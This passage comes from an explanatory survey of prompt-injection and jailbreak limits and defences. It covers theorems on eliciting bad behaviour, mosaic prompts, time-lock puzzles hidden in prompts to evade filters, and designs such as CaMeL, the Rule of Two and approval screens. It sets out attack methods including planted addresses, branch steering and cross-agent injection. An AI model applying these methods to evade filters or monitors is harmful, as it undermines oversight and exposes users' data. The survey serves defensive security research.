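The version for finite context windows has a further difficulty. The search program in step 3 has to contain the checker, so the contradiction arises only if some prompt needs a program longer than the checker itself. A million tokens of text is about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits, and a program that prints the text need not be much longer than that. A filter with 86 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.4 billion bits, so there would be no contradiction unless it could be compressed enormously. Vassilev also counts the theorem as satisfied if the statement is false of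 every blocked prompt, because the checker then accepts no proof, but the theorem is supposed to establish that a true statement is unprovable.

NIST's conclusion may still be correct for chatbots that answer open-ended requests, and the results of adaptive attacks are a good reason to think it is. But the paper's use of Gödel's reasoning does not prove it.

### Prompts that bring out a bad component

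Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that does yield misleading prompts, though it needs stronger assumptions about the model. They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Training can make α, the weight of the bad component, very small. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that is more typical of the bad component is evidence that the bad component is producing the text. After a prompt s, the bad component's weight is

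$$w(s) = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s) + (1 - \alpha) P_+(s)}$$

Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. The odds of the bad component start at 1 to 999, and ten sentences multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. The table also shows a model whose bad component starts with a thousandth of that weight.

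| Sentences in the prompt | Weight if α = 0.001 | Weight if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only ten more sentences.

The general theorem measures behaviour on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and makes three assumptions. The bad component has some weight, so α is above 0. Its average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And when sentences come from the bad component, each one adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

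$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

In the toy case β is log 2, so with α = 0.001 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives just over 15 sentences. To prove the theorem, Wolf and colleagues draw sentences from the bad component. The logarithm of the ratio grows by more than β per sentence on average, and at least one prompt must match or exceed that average. If that prompt is long enough, its ratio outweighs any α above zero.

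Some common defences force the attacker to use a longer prompt but don't rule out the attack. If the developer begins the context with a protective prompt, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to that prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies shift the weight back towards the good component, and the attacker has to offset that shift. If the developer generates n answers and shows the user only the best, the attacker needs another (log n)/β sentences, or about ten for a thousand answers in the toy case.

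Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so for an experiment Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, to write disagreeable statements. They then gave the copy's text to the original as a prompt. They estimated from the theory that about three sentences would be enough to change the original's behaviour, and the observed number was similar. A standard protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

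The theorem assumes that a model has a bad component that persists from sentence to sentence. People often summarise it too broadly, as showing that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. A model that rolled a thousand-sided die before each sentence, and wrote something offensive whenever it rolled a one, would be a counterexample to that summary. Its offensive sentences would have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could make them more likely, because the roll does not depend on the prompt. The theorem does not cover this model because it has no persistent bad component.

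Real language models adapt to their context, so the assumptions are more plausible for them than for the die. But nobody has shown that a trained model contains a component that stays bad under every prompt. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed parameters and no filter around it, and it guarantees bad behaviour only in the model's next sentence.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the pre-trained model it was built on, and a higher β means that a shorter prompt can bring out the behaviour.

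### Filters that have to judge meaning

A developer who cannot remove bad behaviour from a model might try to filter it out. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filters, which look for particular words or patterns, from semantic filters, which evaluate what a text means or what a program does. The paper gives three arguments about the limits of filtering.

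One proved limit concerns programs, which models can read and write. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a program runs a calculation and then deletes the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always recognise destructive programs could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

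Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. The theorem also rules out only a filter that never passes a destructive program and never rejects a harmless one. A filter can still block every destructive program if it rejects every program it cannot prove harmless. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on gatekeeping AI agents, states the limit of this approach in its title. A gatekeeper that leaves some safe programs uncertified is inconvenient but can still be secure.

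The argument about encoded replies works for texts of limited length. Suppose a filter allows reply A and blocks reply B, and the user has told the model to use a code that swaps them. When the model sends A, the user reads B. Glukhov and colleagues require a semantic filter to treat an encoded text like the original if the recipient can decode it. A suitable code can swap any allowed text for any forbidden one, and the filter does not know which code is in use. If P is the set of allowed replies and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, the only consistent choices are

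$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter checks only the reply. But the user has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that also checks the prompt might detect the explanation. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the prompt and reply together, so the proof does not cover it.

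Glukhov and colleagues' remaining argument applies even to a filter that judges every individual text perfectly. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment, shares functions with ordinary backup software. A user who knows how the parts fit together can ask for them in separate conversations, none of which contains anything a filter should block. The researchers call these requests mosaic prompts. They point out that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, where several robots carry out a poisoning because each performs a step that looks harmless.

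Even if a filter allows only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", a user can extract a forbidden answer one bit at a time, provided the model follows instructions accurately and the filter lets the requests through. At 8 bits per character, an answer of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests. A developer could make this impractical by limiting the number of requests or by comparing requests from the same account.

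Mosaic prompts also require the user to know how to combine the pieces. Every forbidden answer is made up of harmless letters, but a user who can put them in the right order already has the answer. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring, and stop expecting a better classifier to solve it.

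### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show how an attacker could exploit this difference.

Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open but only after a certain amount of computation. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard design in 1996. The sender multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, picks a number r and asks for

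$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square r, keep the remainder after division by n, and repeat this t times. Extra computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The sender, who knows the primes, can first reduce the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77, and a solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 straight away. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the solver has to do vastly more work than the sender.

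An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the answer to a puzzle unlocks it, and hides both the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker has a small model write the prompt, but replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random. The prompt then reads like any other text from that model. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

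Ball and colleagues also proved versions for stronger filters. In the table, a polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Filter | Assumption | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes | A model built to find and solve the puzzle |
| Any polynomial-time prompt filter | One-way functions exist: easy to compute, hard to reverse | A secret key that the attacker shares with the model |
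| Any polynomial-time prompt filter | Public-key encryption exists | A model that holds the matching private key |
| Output filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Harm that depends on a puzzle hidden in the reply |
| Filter that rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark can survive the rewriting | A model built to respond to the hidden message |

None of these assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A faster method for 3-SAT that still takes more than polynomial time does not by itself break the cryptography. One-way functions, public-key encryption and the squaring puzzle would all fail if P equalled NP, which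 is still an open question. A large quantum computer could also solve the squaring puzzle quickly. Other puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues did not settle whether their main theorem holds for those puzzles. Vassilev, Wolf, Glukhov and Tramèr's theorems do not depend on cryptographic assumptions.

The main limitation is that these theorems show only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues designed the target model to look for hidden puzzles, and the formal version also has a list of harmful requests to compare with the decrypted text. They acknowledge that the model's behaviour is contrived. The output theorem is more artificial, because it defines a reply as harmful when it contains a suitable puzzle.

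They answer that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. Programmers regarded a flaw in contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum as a theoretical oddity until 2016, when a thief used it to take more than $60 million. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish how likely the same is here. The theorems matter most to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because a dishonest supplier could build in the behaviour on purpose. They matter less to a developer that trained its own model, although someone may have poisoned the training data.

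Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that intelligence and judgment belong in the same system. Their proofs cover only filters that can query the model but have no access to its internals. Anthropic's newest classifier uses a probe that reads the model's internal representations, so the proofs do not establish whether it works.

### Detecting an altered input

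Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered picture and classifying it correctly are closely linked tasks. Researchers in image recognition had long assumed that detection was easier. The proof works for any measure of distance under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

A detector here either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust around a picture x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every picture within that distance. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that always gives a label and is robust up to distance ε/2.

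Given an altered picture x̂, the classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because the original x is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever picture x′ it finds, the distances satisfy

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

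so x′ is close enough to x for the detector's label to be right. A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε. The option to reject therefore gains at most a factor of two in distance, if computing time is no object. In practice it matters, because for a neural network the search would take far too long.

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published results were plausible. One detector was reported to achieve 75 per cent accuracy against changes up to a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, somebody could use it to build a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30 per cent. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a similar improvement. Their designers had either unknowingly made a breakthrough or overestimated their defences, and later attacks broke many of the detectors. Most of the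 designers had tested only against fixed attacks. One team reported robustness to changes in handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit.

The theorem shows only that a very good detector would imply the existence of a very good, though slow, classifier, not that detection is impossible. It does not apply directly to prompts, because there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two texts are in meaning. For filters on language models, it is mainly a reason to be suspicious when a simple detector appears to solve a problem that no one else has solved.

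The theorem is also relevant to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that NIST's taxonomy describes. Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, which is right 90 per cent of the time and hard to alter, and 1,000 faint clues, each right 55 per cent of the time and easy to alter. If the faint clues are independent, a majority vote of them is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker can reverse all of them with a change too small to notice. A classifier that has to withstand this attack must rely on the strong clue, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to 90 per cent.

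Tramèr reports that Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that some tasks have an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness, however much computing power the classifier uses. Detectors face the same trade-off. If every sufficiently accurate classifier fails at distance ε, every equally accurate detector must fail at 2ε, because a detector robust at 2ε would yield a classifier robust at ε. (Tramèr's text gives ε/2 for the detector, apparently by mistake.) The trade-off need not exist for every task. Researchers generally assume that people recognise ordinary pictures both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a machine could too.

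### From theorems to working systems

A defence can be useful even if it has been proved that some input defeats it. Every password system lets in a stranger who enters the correct password, but it is secure because finding that password would take too many guesses. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second.

The theorems contain little information about how much effort an attack takes. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt. Wolf and colleagues give a bound on the prompt's length, but an attacker needs a good imitation of the model's bad component to write one. Ball and colleagues describe an attack that takes little effort, but only on a model built to allow it. The evidence that attacks on actual products are practical comes from experiments.

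This affects how strongly the June 2026 proof can support arguments about policy. NIST uses it to argue against "one and done" security, in which a developer installs guardrails and considers the job finished. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates against newly discovered prompts, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

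The advice to update defences continuously is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. The theorem is compatible with updates that make attacks a thousand times harder and with updates that barely make them harder at all, and only testing can show which is the case. The UK AI Security Institute's timings of jailbreaks are better evidence for continuous updating than Gödel's theorem is.

The theorems concern which texts a model or filter accepts, but a system's defences can also include limits on what its software can do. If an email assistant has no tool for forwarding mail or otherwise sending data out, no prompt can make it forward anything, even if it completely misleads the model. Vassilev's further claim in the announcement, that some prompt could always defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system, is therefore too broad.

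Programmers have dealt with Rice's theorem for decades. They cannot decide what every possible program will do, so they write programs in restricted forms whose important properties a computer can check. The designer of an agent can similarly limit it to a small set of actions and prove properties of those actions, without determining what every email means.

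## Designing systems that limit the harm

Since no current mitigation stops every attack, NIST (2025) recommends that designers assume a model exposed to attackers will produce malicious output, and that they restrict what that output can do. It suggests, for example, using several models with different permissions and letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

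The approach applies least privilege, an old principle of computer security that each part of a system should have only the permissions its task requires. Ordinary code enforces the permissions, so they hold even if an attacker completely misleads the model. A common example is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

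### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data by planting text only if an agent can reach private data, reads text the attacker can write, and can send data out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An assistant that reads a mailbox and forwards messages meets all three conditions. Willison advises users never to combine the three. A company can fix data leaks in its own product, but it can't protect people who connect that product to tools made by others.

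A single tool can sometimes give an attacker everything needed to steal data. Willison cites a GitHub connector that let agents read public issues (which anyone can write), open private code and publish proposed changes. The ways data can leave are also easy to overlook, because an agent without an email tool can still leak data through a web request, an image or a link that the user clicks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a rule for developers. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

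- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C covers more than theft, since an agent that can change state might also delete files or buy something. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The table shows Meta's options for a hypothetical email assistant, with the main drawback of each.

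| Property removed | Restriction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It can't help with mail from strangers |
| B | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data | It can't work on the user's real mailbox |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It can't answer new contacts by itself |

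Developers may misjudge which properties an agent has. Cline's issue-answering agent might have seemed to lack property B because it had no permission to publish software. But it shared storage with a publishing job, which gave an attacker a route to the credentials.

Meta allows an agent to switch configurations during a session. It might browse the web first, then give up external communication before it opens internal systems. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey uses computer-checked proofs to show that the order of such steps matters for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance.

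Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and permissions but a model that never obeys planted text. Let D be the set of pairs of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending the agent messages and watching what comes back. The agent is secure if

$$D_{\text{agent}} \subseteq D_{\text{reference}}$$

so that planted instructions reveal nothing the attacker couldn't have learned from the agent's normal work. Suppose a user lets the assistant send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar then adds no leak, because a genuine request would have had the same result. A planted instruction to include a private reset code does add one.

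Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could trigger. Withdrawing the tools later is not enough, because an agent that reads a hostile email and then a secret can leak the secret before it loses its sending tool. Even if it loses the tool before reading the secret, it may already have leaked private data held in its memory. By the same reasoning, Meta's browsing agent is safe only if it starts with nothing private in memory.

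The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The definition of security also doesn't require the agent to be useful, so an agent that isn't allowed to do anything is perfectly secure. Restricting tools can make an agent less useful, since an assistant that loses its sending tool before reading an email can't reply to it.

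### Separating reading from acting

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed a way for an assistant to keep its tools. The design has two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that stores outside text in variables, so that the privileged model handles only their names. A request to summarise the latest email goes through these steps:

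1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to forward other messages, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model only if it can check that answer first, for example against a fixed list of categories.

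Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats everything the user enters as trustworthy, including text pasted from a web page.

Even when the design works as intended, an attacker can influence what the quarantined model writes. A summary can contain the wrong day for a meeting or an instruction to paste private text into a hostile website. The quarantined model's answer can also leak any private data it received. If it drafts a reply from a stranger's email and the user's calendar, text planted in the email could make it include more calendar entries than the reply needs, and the assistant would then send the reply as planned.

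### How CaMeL handles "send the file Bob asked for"

The two-model pattern does not protect the details of an action when they come from outside text, as they often do. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning).

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the file he asked for. The assistant has to get the file's name and Bob's address from the meeting notes, where an attacker has replaced Bob's address with their own. In the two-model pattern, the privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the file. The quarantined model finds the attacker's address in the notes, and the controller sends the file there, so the attacker steals the file without changing the plan.

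CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. For this request it might write:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes("Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which file did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
file    = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), it attaches labels called capabilities to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A new value inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

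$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(x_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{sources}(x_k)$$

where the program computed z from x₁ to xₖ. In this case the labels would build up as follows.

| Value | Sources | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The notes file, which other people can edit | Contains the false address |
| name | The notes file | None, but the attacker could have changed it |
| address | The notes file | Is the attacker's address |
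| file | The notes file and the user's storage | None, because the name was correct |

The attacker's address looks like any other, but its label shows that it came from a file other people can edit. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. A policy for sending email might require that the user has already approved the recipient, or that the recipient has permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both tests, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user. The interpreter doesn't have to recognise the attack, so the proved limits on filters don't apply to it.

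The result depends on the policy. If the attacker left Bob's address alone but changed the file name to that of a salary list, a policy that checks only the recipient would let the message through. A policy that checks who may read the file would stop it, unless Bob also has access to the salary list, in which case CaMeL would send him the wrong file.

### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

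In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define an agent as having control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL guarantees this for a single agent and also enforces whatever policies its owner has set. If the plan has branches, outside text can affect which one the agent takes, but it can't add new ones. The guarantee doesn't cover whether any value is true, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, notes that planted text can still alter the value stored in a variable.

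The protection makes agents less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but with no attack present the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that undefended agents completed 75.3 per cent of the same tasks with GPT-4.1 and 88.7 per cent with GPT-5.5. The two papers used different set-ups, so comparing their figures gives only a rough estimate of how much usefulness is lost.

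*AutoDojo* compared the same models with and without each of ten defences, revising its planted text after each attempt. It found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but CaMeL also caused the largest drop in tasks completed on four of the five models. This is some of the first evidence on how well designs of this kind resist adaptive attacks, though the attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded and did not know which defence it faced.

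CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL is demanding because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's results before seeing any of them. Developers therefore have to describe the format of those results in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompt-based defences, because it has to write a program, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

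### When agents instruct other agents

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, with an orchestrator that hands out tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent read the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into a written request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as if its user had written it, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

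The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 trials for each entry.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
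| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

When CaMeL was applied to each agent separately, every attack that got past it crossed from one agent to another in this way. The benchmark's attacks were too weak to test the newest models well, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unprotected. The case for multi-CaMeL rests more on its design than on these scores of zero.

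### Six design patterns

CaMeL is meant for a general-purpose assistant, but many agents have narrower jobs and can use simpler protection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs built on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

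| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
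| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text | Corrupt the values it returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the material the reply uses |

Map-reduce suits an agent that searches a folder for invoices and sends them to the accounts department. An attacker can plant a file that tricks the model reading it into classifying it as an invoice, but they gain little, because they could have submitted a fake invoice anyway. Context minimisation protects a company from customers who try to manipulate its chatbot. If a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's message into a database search and then deletes the message, any text meant to win a huge discount is gone before the chatbot writes its quote.

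These patterns work by making agents less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

### Agents that use a screen

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is especially hard to plan for, because its next click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write a branching plan that covers what the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

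An attacker can exploit the branches in an agent's plan, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the model that processed the screen classified the notice as real. The agent then followed its plan for cookie notices, clicked and landed on the attacker's site. Policies are little help here, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

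Google uses a looser version of the two-model idea in Chrome. The model that plans the browser agent's actions also reads web pages, so planted text can mislead it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. This second model sees a description of the action but no web content. Chrome also lets the agent read only websites relevant to the task, and click and type on only some of those. A fixed rule allows the planning model to write only known public web addresses, because a made-up address could carry private data.

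The critic is still a model, and a misled planner might propose an action that looks relevant. Chrome also launched with a simpler version of the website limits, without the separate list of read-only sites. University of Washington researchers used ChatGPT Atlas to steal data from one website through another in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, though an attacker would first have to get a prompt injection to work.

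### Writing policies and delegating tasks

CaMeL's policies are short Python functions that someone has to write and maintain. Without them, its guarantee covers only the plan, and the file meant for Bob goes to the attacker. Peters-Gill and Foerster both ran their tests without policies, so their results don't show how well people can write them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users could write and maintain them. Policies can also go out of date. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an analysis of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents found that permissions chosen in advance may not fit later situations.

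User requests differ in how much of the action they specify. "Change my address to this one" specifies all of it. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and recipient to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the actions themselves to outside text. *AutoDojo* found that attacks work best on this last kind of request. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fixed attack succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time on such requests, compared with 54.6 and 36.2 per cent on the two more precise kinds.

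Three other systems that restrict an agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent in every category. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by limiting the agent to read-only tools on many of the open-ended tasks. This stops an attacker from changing anything, but it presumably also prevents the agent from completing some of the work the user asked for.

### Approval by habit

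When a policy can't settle a case, or a task needs all three of Meta's properties, the system usually asks the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

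In a more worrying controlled study, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for coding work, and each saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total by only six, to 943. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. The classifier is also a filter that attackers can study. It missed 7 per cent of synthetic attacks in a separate exercise, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

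People may approve bad actions because the approval request doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most commercial products still show only a raw command on a single line.

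*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

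The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
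| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen gave more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The conditions also made it easier to pay attention, since reviewing requests was their only task, half the requests were unsafe, and they made only a dozen decisions, which left little time to form a habit. Anthropic's testers, who came across one dangerous command in the middle of other work, approved it 86 per cent of the time.

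The scope of the user's approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, approval lets the agent use its sending tool once. Planted text can make the agent use up that approval by sending private data before it sends the reply the user had in mind. If the approval covers only the exact message, the attacker can't substitute another. An attacker who can time the agent's replies may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text, but that leak is far smaller.

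Asking users for approval less often might make them pay more attention. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though plans may also need correcting more often. A user could approve a CaMeL plan before the agent has read any outside text, and later see only the cases that the policies can't settle. The plan would not show the false address in the notes, so the user would still have to check the request to send Bob's file carefully.

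### Logging and recovery

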